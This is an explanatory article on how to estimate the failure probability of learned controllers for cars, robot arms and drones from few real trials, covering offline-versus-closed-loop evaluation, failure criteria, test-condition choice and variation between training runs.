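# Establishing the reliability of learned controllers from small numbers of safety-critical trials

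## What a learned controller is and why its real tests are few

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has been trained rather than hand-programmed to turn sensor readings into control commands. Learned controllers steer cars, fly drones and move robot arms; research papers often call them policies. People need to know how often a controller fails before they rely on it, and the most direct way to find out is to run it on the real machine and count the failures. These runs are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers often do only ten to a few hundred.

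*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a learned controller for lane-keeping, built at the chip company NVIDIA. The network takes one image from a camera behind the windshield and outputs one number, the curvature of the path the car should follow. The car steers to match that curvature, the camera takes another image, and the process repeats 30 times a second. At 100 km/h, the car travels a little under a metre between images.

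Engineers train such a network in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record what a human does and adjust the network until its commands match the human's. Bojarski and colleagues collected about 72 hours of driving and minimised the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's command and the driver's. In reinforcement learning, the program has no example to copy. It tries out commands, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the commands that brought higher rewards. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car this way on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control, and the car learned to follow the lane in a handful of attempts.

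Recent systems move much of this training into simulators that are themselves neural networks. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a driving controller in such a simulator and then used the controller in a real driver-assistance system. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning in a learned simulator to train a driving controller further.

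### How small errors compound

A controller's commands change what its sensors record next. Suppose the network points the car half a degree left of the road's direction and doesn't correct it. At 100 km/h the car drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres a second, and after four seconds it is about a metre off centre. The camera now shows the lane from a position that a careful human driver rarely occupied, so the training data hold few examples of the right command. The next command is therefore likely to be worse than the last, a problem researchers call compounding error.

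Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the worst case. Let ε be the chance of a wrong command at one time step, measured in the situations that the human expert met, and let T be the number of steps in the run. If a mistake had no effect on later situations, the expected number of mistakes would be T × ε. But a first mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, where the controller may err at every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a chance of roughly ε each time, and can lead to a total of up to T mistakes, so the expected number is at most T² × ε. For a one-minute run at 30 steps a second, T is 1,800. If ε is one in 10,000, the first formula gives 0.18 mistakes and the second gives 324. A controller that reliably recovers from mistakes stays much nearer the first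 figure.

More data of the same kind does not always help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track it could fall off. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the program learned nothing from them about recovery. The researchers then let the program drive, asked the human for the correct steering in the situations it reached, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of this, the kart no longer fell off.

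On a real road, that remedy means letting a poor controller drive. Bojarski and colleagues avoided this by adding images from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated views. They paired each image with a command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. They warned that without such examples the car slowly drifts off the road.

A later paper, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), considers commands that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. It proves that the error of smooth, deterministic controllers in operation can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is faster than the T² formula, even where the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations limit this growth. In the paper's simulations, controllers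 that commit to several commands at a time also limited it.

### Why a low error on recorded data does not imply safe driving

An offline test runs the controller on recorded data and compares its commands with the human driver's. The commands have no effect on the vehicle or the data. In a closed-loop test, the commands move a real or simulated vehicle and so affect what its sensors record next. Offline tests are cheap, exactly repeatable and harmless, so they would save a lot of work if they predicted closed-loop results.

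*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested how well a network's steering error on recorded drives predicts its driving performance in simulation. The team trained 45 networks that differed in architecture, training method and amount of data (from 0.2 to 80 hours). Each network steered a car in the driving simulator CARLA while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips to a goal, and the main results come from a town and weather absent from the training data. The team correlated the squared steering error on recordings with the share of trips completed. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, and 1 means the relation is perfectly linear.

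The correlation was 0.39 for recordings from a single forward camera on the expert's own path. It rose to 0.54 for recordings in which the researchers had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 for recordings from three cameras, two of them angled to the sides. Both changes add views from off the ideal path, where compounding errors take the car. However, the researchers discarded the half of the models with the higher offline error before calculating the correlations, and narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation.

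Two of the networks had similar offline errors, but one crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most of its trips. One large mistake in a bend barely changes an error averaged over thousands of images. Errors of the same size also give the same average whether they alternate between left and right, which makes a car weave slightly, or all point one way, which puts it off the road.

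In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the 2018 comparison under harder conditions. They tested 82 models, some of them variants of the same network with parts randomly switched off, on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. They measured closed-loop performance with a driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Two error measures that had correlated at 0.65 and 0.64 with the share of trips completed in the 2018 study correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new measure that gives more weight to images on which the model's own predictions are unstable reached 0.69. Trials with small remote-controlled cars gave broadly similar results, though on the longer outdoor routes the plain error predicted the driving score better than the weighted one.

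Some newer offline scores predict closed-loop driving even better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from two benchmarks. Across seven methods, distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, where a perfect predictor would give −1. A composite offline score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, reached 0.90 across eight methods. With only eight methods, a rough 95% interval for this correlation is about 0.5 to 0.98. The driving score also penalises slowness, so it doesn't measure only safety, and the collision component of the offline score had a correlation of just 0.45 with it.

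All of this evidence comes from simulation, apart from the model cars. In the largest recent comparison on real hardware, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested controllers for a robot arm that picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. He scored 82 saved versions of four kinds of controller on held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 real trials. The kind with the lowest offline error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials the arm never left its resting position, a failure that recorded demonstrations cannot contain, because the human always moved. The ranking by offline error reversed the ranking by real success, partly because the controllers were scored over different lengths of time. But two kinds scored over the same length had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. Cowling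 studied one task in one laboratory. A second robot study, *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), found a correlation of 0.08 between the best offline loss and success at an insertion task.

Offline error can therefore reveal a broken training run, and a well-chosen measure of it can help rank driving programs. No study here supports using it to estimate how often a controller fails. That requires running the controller in closed loop and counting its failures.

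### Failure probability, failure rate and confidence bounds

A trial, the unit of counting, is one run of the controller from a set start to a set end, scored by a rule the testers fixed beforehand. The failure probability is the chance that a trial drawn from stated conditions ends in failure. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per mile of operation. A probability suits a task with a natural end, such as a landing or a grasp, while a rate suits continuous operation, such as highway driving.

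If failures occur independently and at a constant rate r per kilometre, a trial of d kilometres has a failure probability of

p = 1 − e^(−r × d), and conversely r = −ln(1 − p) / d.

The lane-following car in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) drove 3 km between interventions, when a human takes control. Counting each intervention as a failure gives a rate of one third per kilometre, or about 0.54 per mile. At a steady 30 km/h, that is ten failures an hour. On a 250-metre road like the one Kendall and colleagues used, the same rate gives a failure probability of about 8% per trial, rising to 28% over 1 km and 96% over 10 km. A failure probability means little without the length of the trial. These probabilities are also inaccurate if failures cluster. If every intervention happens at the same sharp bend, 250-metre trials that include the bend fail far more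 than 8% of the time, while the rest almost never fail.

Both quantities can only be estimated from trials. Bojarski and colleagues drove 10 miles on a New Jersey highway without an intervention, so the observed failure rate was zero. But a controller that fails once every 20 miles on average would also complete 10 miles without a failure about 60% of the time.

An upper confidence bound is a limit on how high the true failure probability could reasonably be, given the data. The method used to calculate it gives a bound below the true value in at most a stated share of repetitions, such as 5%. If many teams each ran the same number of trials on the same controller under the same conditions, luck would give them different failure counts and hence different bounds, but at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true failure probability. A single team cannot tell whether its own bound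 is too low. The 95% describes how the method performs over repetitions, not the chance that this particular controller is safe. More trials generally bring the bound closer to the true value, but however many are run, it does not apply to weather, roads or starting positions outside the stated conditions.

### Why there are so few real trials

The main burden of real trials is the people and time they need. When Kendall and colleagues' car left its lane, the safety driver had to take over and return it to a valid starting position before the next attempt, and the team had to discard some attempts because other drivers wanted to use the road. Each of Cowling's trials lasted at most 30 seconds but also took minutes of attention and a reset by hand. His 930 trials were divided among 82 versions, or about 11 each. He puts the uncertainty of a success rate from ten trials at about 15 percentage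 points either way, which is roughly one standard error. A 95% interval for five successes in ten trials extends from about 24% to 76%.

Failures can also cause harm. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, cite a humanoid robot that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment, and a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. A human supervisor reduces the danger but adds to the cost and cuts short some of the runs that would have been most informative. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), safety concerns confine closed-loop evaluation of camera-based driving to simulation.

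Teams also retrain their controllers as new data arrive, often every few weeks, and trials of the old version are uncertain evidence about the new one. Cowling trained one kind of controller four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials, although the four versions' offline errors differed by about 1%. If retraining on identical data can change behaviour that much, a team needs a good reason to pool trials across versions.

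### Looking for faults and estimating how often they occur

With so few trials available, the purpose of each one matters. Fault-finding tests use situations in which the controller is likely to fail, so that engineers can repair it. Estimating tests draw situations from the stated conditions in proportion to how often they occur, so that the share of failures reflects the failure rate in use. The CARLA-based benchmark Bench2Drive, for instance, has 220 routes, each built around one difficult scenario, so completing 70% of them does not imply a 30% failure probability on an ordinary trip.

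Suppose a team stages 20 abrupt cut-ins by another car and the controller collides in five. The result is alarming and useful to the engineers. But if such cut-ins occur on one trip in 1,000, they cause only about one collision per 4,000 trips. A test that estimates the overall failure probability from 100 ordinary trips would probably miss the fault, because those trips have less than a one-in-ten chance of including even one such cut-in.

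## Fixing the failure criterion and the test conditions

A failure probability is defined for one controller, one scoring rule and one set of operating conditions. If testers change any of these partway through, or settle them only after seeing results, the failure count no longer estimates a definite probability. In a test of 20 runs, the scoring of a single doubtful run changes the failure rate by five percentage points. Testers therefore need to write down their choices before the first trial.

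### The failure rule

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot pouring ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hovered over the table for a few seconds, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three researchers watching called this a failure, and the third called it a success. To settle such cases, the paper recommends a rule that defines success as picking up the cup, pouring all the ice into the sink and returning the cup to the table without tipping it over. The task's designer should write the rule and someone else should apply it, which makes gaps in the wording easier to spot.

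Numerical thresholds matter as much as wording. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. To count a grasp as successful, one team required the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. A third team scored the same runs twice, using different thresholds, and the success rate changed by nearly 20 percentage points.

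A failure criterion can also favour a controller that does nothing. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) withdraws nine of its own claims, and one of the mistakes it reports is an outcome measure that favoured a robot that stood still. Cowling's robot arm, which hardly ever left its resting position, would have had a near-perfect record under a rule that counted only collisions. A safety test therefore needs to record whether the machine did its job as well as whether it did harm. The method of calculating the summary figure also needs to be fixed in advance, since one of the withdrawn claims held under only one of four ways of averaging the error.

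If sensors record the relevant quantities, a program can apply the rule. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on recorded signals over time. For an arm pushing a bowl, their formula required the arm's tip to be above a set height whenever its contact sensor registered a touch. The calculation also shows by how much each run met or broke the rule.

Some questions have to be answered by a human observer, and the same researchers recommend a checklist of intermediate steps. One of their pancake-flipping controllers flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but succeeded in only 4, because it usually failed to pick the pancake up afterwards. A checklist like this helps engineers find the fault, but testers still need one overall rule for counting failures. Otherwise, they can choose the most flattering item later.

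### The controller version

Gao and colleagues point out that changing the control rate, or how many past observations the network receives, changes the system under test, even if the trained network is the same. Their survey describes a robot controller called π0 that predicts 50 commands at a time. At 20 commands a second, the robot carries out 16 of them before the network plans again. At 50 commands a second, it carries out 25. New images therefore cannot change the plan for 0.8 seconds at the lower rate and 0.5 seconds at the higher rate. A record of the network's weights alone would not show which settings were used.

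A published description may also be insufficient. Abuelsamen found eight papers whose released code contained a different value or term from the one in print. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of robot-control models, found that every system it evaluated had a record linking each run to its weights and configuration. But no system had complete evaluations of three independently trained versions, so the results describe particular trained networks and give little information about how retrained ones would perform.

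Adjusting a system during testing causes a similar problem. If engineers recalibrate a camera after trial 12, the first 12 trials tested a different system. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting trials used to improve a system separately from trials used to measure it. Otherwise, a team can keep adjusting until a run of successes appears and then report that run.

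### Start, end and interrupted trials

The starting conditions of a trial include the machine's state as well as its position. A car that is already rolling or still settling on its suspension may respond differently to the same command. Each trial also needs a time limit, because otherwise an operator can let a slow run continue if it looks promising and stop it early if it doesn't.

The rule must also state whether the controller may try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. Allowing a second attempt raises the success rate to 91% without any improvement in the controller.

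The way a team counts interrupted runs can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose that in 20 trials, 14 finish safely, two end in a crash, and the operator stops four. The failure rate is 10% if the team counts the stopped runs as safe, 12.5% if it drops them, and 30% if it counts them as failures. Operators tend to stop runs that look dangerous, so dropping those runs is likely to remove the ones most prone to failure. A team can reasonably exclude a run for a cause unrelated to the controller, such as a power cut in the building, if it listed that cause beforehand.

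*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) gives rules for classifying failures by a robot arm that moves objects between bins. An object counts as a permanent failure if it is lost outside the work area, if the robot drops it and never collects it, or if a safety stop occurs while the robot is handling it. A timeout or an operator's stop counts as an unfinished attempt, which shows only that the task would have taken longer than the time observed. This suits a study of speed, where a slow robot may eventually succeed. In a study of the probability of failing within a fixed time, a timeout is a failure.

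The failure criterion also needs to cover missing results. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, keeps the number of test cases fixed and counts a missing final result as a failure, so a software crash cannot improve a controller's score. For tests with people present, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what assistance and interruptions to allow, how to count them, and what evidence will show that the robot completed the task.

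### Choosing the operating conditions

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding controllers from five starting arrangements, five times each. The overall success rates were 72% and 80%. Both controllers succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. A tester could have reported almost any success rate for either controller by changing the mix of arrangements.

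The researchers later reorganised their laboratory and retested one of the controllers from four of the same starting arrangements of the shirt. The controller had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier trials from these arrangements, but it failed in all eight new ones. A controller with a steady 65% success rate would fail eight times in a row in only about one in 4,400 such tests. Because the researchers had matched the starting arrangements, they could suspect that something else in the surroundings had changed. A description of the test conditions therefore needs to cover lighting, background and camera position as well as the object.

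Testers can draw conditions at random from expected use, lay them out in a grid, or pick deliberately hard cases. Suppose condition i makes up a share wᵢ of expected use, and the controller fails in it with probability pᵢ. The failure probability in use is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

Drawing test conditions at random from expected use automatically weights each condition by how often it is expected to occur. A grid normally weights every combination equally, and a set of hard cases puts most of the weight on conditions where the failure probability pᵢ is high.

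If fog affects 2% of trips, a car that fails on 1% of clear-weather trips and 20% of foggy trips has a failure probability of 1.38% in use. A grid with equal numbers of clear and foggy trials would give an expected failure share of 10.5%, and a test with only foggy trips would give 20%. The team would have to reweight these test results by how often fog occurs to get the failure probability in use.

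To draw test conditions at random, the team must know what expected use looks like, and a small sample can easily miss rare conditions, such as the abrupt cut-ins. The draw must also be independent of the controller's performance. For a smaller version of its benchmark, *LIBERO-MAX* used a random-number generator to select 800 cases from a fixed list, without reference to any controller's results.

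Testing on a grid of conditions or on hard cases is useful for finding faults. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings in an established simulated benchmark. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard version fell to 0%, and some kept making grasping motions after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. This is strong evidence that the models had memorised much of the task.

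A fixed set of ordinary cases can also mislead. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks. The training data vary the blocks' starting positions, but the official test always uses the same ones. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, one controller's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. New task sequences with the block positions unchanged shifted the averages of the three controllers tested by at most 0.11. More trials from the official starting positions would have made the 4.17 estimate more precise without revealing the weakness.

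### A J-turn controller outside its training conditions

A J-turn is a stunt in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and carries on in the same direction, now facing forwards. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested G-Maneuver, a learned controller for this manoeuvre. G-Maneuver schedules five phases, from reverse acceleration to final braking, with a fixed command in each. The result depends largely on two thresholds: the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and the change of heading at which it starts to counter-steer.

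The controller's developers had worked on simulated dry asphalt with a single starting state, and the reported success rate was 90.11%. The training score combined the final heading error, collisions and jerkiness. A car could score well while still sliding if its final heading was correct.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues therefore wrote a separate acceptance rule. The car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active, and settle before the controller handed back control. Throughout the last half second, it could rotate at no more than 20 degrees a second, and its direction of travel could differ by at most 15 degrees from the direction it pointed.

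To choose the test conditions, they used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that traces hazards to unsafe control decisions. For each requirement or physical limit, they asked how the manoeuvre could violate it, which measurement would reveal the violation, which control decision would cause it, and which condition would make that decision more likely. For example, a tyre slides when the controller demands more force than the road surface can supply. Sideways acceleration reveals the problem, and a slippery road makes it more likely, so they made weather a test parameter. Asking the same questions about incomplete turns, runaway rotation and excessive roll led them to include the starting state and the two switching thresholds as parameters too. The analysis left out actuator faults, sensor errors and other road users.

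To check the test setup, the researchers added two parameters that should have made no difference. They ran each of the 1,152 combinations in the full grid once in the CARLA simulator.

| Parameter | Values tested | Share of trials accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 4.9% in fog; 20.1–22.6% otherwise |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | 0% at 0.5 s; 17.0–27.1% otherwise |
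| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | 48.3% at 10 m/s; 0.7–14.6% otherwise |
| Heading change at which counter-steering starts | 75°, 90°, 105° | effect depends on reverse speed |
| Time of day | day, night | 16.8% and 17.0% |
| Running time after hand-off | 0, 5, 10 s | 16.7–17.2% |

The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%). In 20 of these it was still rotating or sliding at hand-off, which left 195 accepted trials (16.9%). Of the others, 666 stopped short of 170 degrees, including 299 that turned less than 30 degrees, and 271 turned too far.

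The choice of scoring rule changed which settings looked best. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and included any turning after hand-off. It counted 156 successes, but only 80 of them passed the stricter rule. It also rejected 115 trials that the stricter rule accepted, 73 of them only because resetting the scene had triggered a collision flag. The setting with the highest built-in score, a reverse speed of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105 degrees, had a 54.2% success rate. Under the stricter rule, it had no successes because the car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way after hand-off.

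The 16.9% is a share of a grid, so it depends on which values the researchers included. Leaving out the two highest reverse speeds would have raised it to 31.4% without any change in how the car drove. There is also no reason to think that a quarter of real J-turns happen in fog, or that a quarter begin half a second after someone places the car on the road.

The comparison with 90.11% also needs care. The researchers attribute almost all of the drop to test conditions that training had not covered, but those conditions include different values of the controller's switching thresholds, which engineers would normally fix before using the car. The best pair of thresholds passed 56.2% of its trials, or 75% if the half-second waits are excluded. During those waits, the car was probably still settling after the simulator placed it in the scene. The fog result is also hard to interpret because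 the car was already rolling when those trials began. The study gives good evidence that the controller is sensitive to its starting state and thresholds, but a poor estimate of how often it would fail on a road.

A full grid grows quickly as parameters are added, so the researchers also designed a four-stage search and replayed it on the recorded results. The search began with 128 corner points, which combined the lowest and highest values of each parameter in every type of weather. Where two tested points on a line gave different outcomes, it tested halfway between them, using 60 more trials. It then used 32 trials to test the middle of the grid. Finally, it tested the neighbours of accepted points until it had enclosed the safe regions, which took another 411 trials.

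This search ran 631 trials, 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. It missed two small regions where the controller occasionally worked. Of the trials it ran, 28.7% were accepted, compared with 16.9% for the full grid, because its last stage concentrated on points near earlier successes. An adaptive search can map where a controller works, but the way it chooses trials biases its raw success rate.

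The team then drove two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in an empty parking lot, at about 6 m/s. Based on the simulation, the car seemed able to complete the manoeuvre at this speed without approaching its physical limits. It turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance, and stayed stable. However, a controller that failed half the time would still complete both turns one time in four. The team also tested none of the settings at which the simulation predicted failure.

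The real runs were more useful for checking the simulator. Simulated and real runs agreed well on total rotation and peak sideslip, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. They disagreed on peak sideways acceleration, which averaged 17.0 m/s² in accepted simulated trials, against 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the real ones. Yet the real car rolled about eight to eleven times as far as the simulated one. Harder cornering should produce more roll, so the simulated suspension was probably too stiff. Any acceptance rule that relied on simulated forces or roll would have been unreliable.

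### Recommended practice and what researchers report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend ways to keep test conditions steady. Testers can overlay a reference image on the live camera view to put objects back in the same place. Testers comparing controllers should alternate between them in one session without telling the evaluator which is running. The same person or group should score every run. People who gave the demonstrations should not be evaluators, since they know which setups help the robot.

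The researchers ask that the written report include the success rule, the number of trials under each condition, the dates of the sessions, and how the starting conditions relate to the training data. They also ask for a statistical analysis and a description of common and surprising failures. In their example, two controllers placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. When one failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The other picked up the bar every time but sometimes took it to the wrong place. Collisions with other objects did not count as failures, which might be acceptable in a study of grasping but would be a serious omission in a safety test.

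Abuelsamen notes that the recommendations leave the number of trials open. Of the 113 papers he surveyed, 89 included experiments on real robots, and 19 of those gave no trial count. Researchers stated a success criterion in 98 papers, but no two criteria were the same. Where they gave a trial count per task or condition, the most common was 10 and the median was 15. Abuelsamen treats his reporting figures as lower bounds because he may have recorded some details as unreported when he had overlooked them.

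Other audits found similar gaps. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers on robot-control models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, with no confidence intervals. Domae and colleagues reviewed nine groups of methods for moving a controller from one robot to another. They could not find counts of safety events, human interventions or recoveries for seven groups, or enough detail about setup or calibration for three. Without this information, a reader cannot tell how much of a high success rate was due to the people running the test.

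Larger simulated benchmarks don't necessarily solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues could establish statistical significance from published scores for only 19.8% of claimed new records on LIBERO, the benchmark that *LIBERO-PRO* modified. Some of the other gains may be real, but checking them requires case-by-case results, which an average score leaves out.

Reporting has improved slightly in the papers Abuelsamen surveyed. About two thirds of those from 2025 onwards give a trial count, compared with three fifths of earlier ones. The number of trials for each task or condition has stayed about the same since 2024.

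## Choosing what to repeat and keeping repeats independent

Suppose a drone controlled by a trained network reaches its target in 36 of 40 flights over a lawn on one afternoon. More flights that afternoon would give a more precise estimate of how often this network fails on this lawn in this weather. Flights on other days would show whether the afternoon was typical, and flights elsewhere would show whether the lawn was. To find out whether the training method reliably produces networks this good, the team has to train more networks and fly them too.

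What to repeat therefore depends on the claim. A company that freezes one network and uses it in many places needs to test it on many days and at many sites, but needs only one training run. A bound for one frozen network does not apply to the next network trained by the same method, so a team that retrains every few weeks has to test each new network or measure how much its networks differ.

Day-to-day variation differs greatly between laboratories. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding controller after reorganising their laboratory, and it failed every time. In *AutoEval* (2025), researchers tested two controllers on three tasks at automated robot-arm stations and repeated the tests two months later. Success rates differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points. A team can't know how much its own results will vary until it has tested on several days.

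### The 2023 drone study

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) tested which types of network could still find a target in unfamiliar surroundings. They repeated individual flights many times, used four sites, and flew one trained network of each type. They had trained the networks on recordings of a human pilot flying a quadrotor towards objects in a wood. Each network received camera images and produced velocity commands.

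All six types use earlier images as well as the current one. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard network that carries a memory from one image to the next. GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN combine such a memory with a differential equation, and the TCN applies a filter across a series of images. NCP and CfC are "liquid" networks, in which the input affects how fast each neuron responds. An NCP solves its equations numerically, while a CfC uses a faster approximate formula. For each type, the researchers searched for the training settings that gave the lowest error on recorded data, then flew the resulting network.

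The target was a red camping chair about 10 metres away. For each network, the chair started on the left, in the centre and on the right of the image equally often. A flight succeeded if the drone stayed within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. It failed if the chair left the view with no prospect of recovery, or if the drone had not reached it after 30 seconds.

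Each network flew 40 times at each of four sites, for a total of 960 flights. Two sites were in the woods, one at the training location and one nearby. The others were a campus lawn and a brick patio with other chairs as distractions. In a separate range test at the training location, each network flew ten times from each of three distances.

| Network | Training woods | Nearby woods | Lawn | Patio | Range test, 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
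|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% | 100% | 90% | 20% |

The CfC network did best on the lawn and the patio, and was the only one to succeed in most flights from 20 metres. On a harder course with three targets and several decoys, it completed 14 of 20 runs (70%), while the LSTM completed 30%.

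The published tables give no intervals. If the flights were independent, the 95% interval would be about 77% to 96% for the CfC network's 36 successes in 40 on the lawn, and about 60% to 98% for its nine successes in ten from 20 metres. The TCN's 5% in the range test must be an error, since ten flights can only give multiples of 10%.

The study also contains a partial repeat, because the 10-metre range test used the same distance and location as the main test in the training woods. Excluding the TCN, four of the five networks did better in the range test, and the fifth, the NCP, had a perfect score both times. Together, the four that improved went from 112 successes in 160 flights (70%) to 35 in 40 (87.5%). If the flights were independent and conditions were unchanged, a difference this large would occur about one time in 30. Something about the session may therefore have helped all the networks,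 although the researchers noted that the chair was in shade during the range test and hard to see.

The flights are good evidence that this CfC network coped better with the lawn than this LSTM did, but weaker evidence about liquid networks in general, because a network of either type from a second training run might have flown quite differently.

### Variation between training runs

Some of the same researchers later measured this variation in simulation (Quach, Chahine and colleagues, 2024, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*). They trained drones to approach a coloured target, then turn left if it was red and right if it was blue. They trained each of four networks five times with the same settings, though chance still affected the initial weights and the course of training. They then tested each resulting network in 100 trials in which the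 target started in a corner of the image.

Three of the four were CfC networks that differed in the timing of their training images. One was trained on images at irregular intervals, at rates between 1 and 10 a second, and the other two on images at a steady 3 or 9 a second.

| Network | Success rate in five training runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid, irregular intervals | 100%, 73%, 89%, 100%, 84% | 89% |
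| Liquid, 3 images a second | 75%, 0%, 97%, 100%, 100% | 74% |
| Liquid, 9 images a second | 0%, 91%, 100%, 0%, 52% | 49% |
| LSTM | 100%, 100%, 100%, 80%, 96% | 95% |

The liquid network with irregular intervals averaged 89% success, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points between training runs. If all five versions had the same success rate, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 3 points over 100 trials each. Most of the spread therefore came from differences between training runs. At 9 images a second, a team that trained only once might have concluded that the method was perfect or useless.

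More trials of the same five networks would barely improve the estimate of the method's average. Its standard error is about 5.1 points, and running 1,000 trials per network instead of 100 would lower it only to about 5.0. Splitting the original 500 trials among ten training runs, with 50 trials each, would lower it to about 3.7.

The worst of five training runs is also a poor guide to how badly a sixth could do. If training runs are interchangeable, the next run has a one-in-six chance of doing worse than all five. It takes 19 runs to reduce that chance to one in 20.

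The networks differed much more on a longer task. Quach and colleagues sent the same five liquid networks through a simulated course of up to 100 targets, starting from ten different layouts. The networks passed an average of 94.4, 4.5, 5.1, 94.2 and 7.2 targets. The overall average of 41 is far from the average of any single network. The third network had succeeded in 89% of the single-target trials but usually failed after about five targets on the course.

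For the real flights, the researchers trained each type of network five times and used the version with the lowest error on held-out recordings. Indoors, the liquid network succeeded in 30 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 5. On an outdoor lawn, the liquid network succeeded 20 times and the LSTM never did. These figures describe selected networks, so they don't show how well a network from a typical training run would fly. The LSTM had the highest average and the smallest spread in simulation, so consistent simulated results did not guarantee good real flights.

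More recently, Cowling (2026) measured training variation on a real robot in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, running 1,340 trials of the ball-and-basket task over 17 days. He tested networks in blocks of ten trials, one from each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. He tested some networks twice, which let him compare the effect of retraining with the ordinary variation between blocks.

In 12 such repeats, the two scores for the same network differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. Differences between training runs were sometimes much larger. Two versions of Diffusion Policy, a controller that generates commands by removing noise from random numbers, were trained on the same 100 demonstrations. One succeeded in six of ten trials, while the other failed in all ten. The second version failed all ten again when Cowling retested it, so the difference was probably in the networks.

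With 200 demonstrations, the comparison was less clear. One version scored 3 and the other 7, but when the second was tested again six days later, it scored only 2. Without the repeat, a reader could easily have attributed the gap to training. For a different controller, ACT, Cowling found no clear difference between training runs. He points out that four runs of ten trials each can reveal only very large differences, such as 3 successes against 9.

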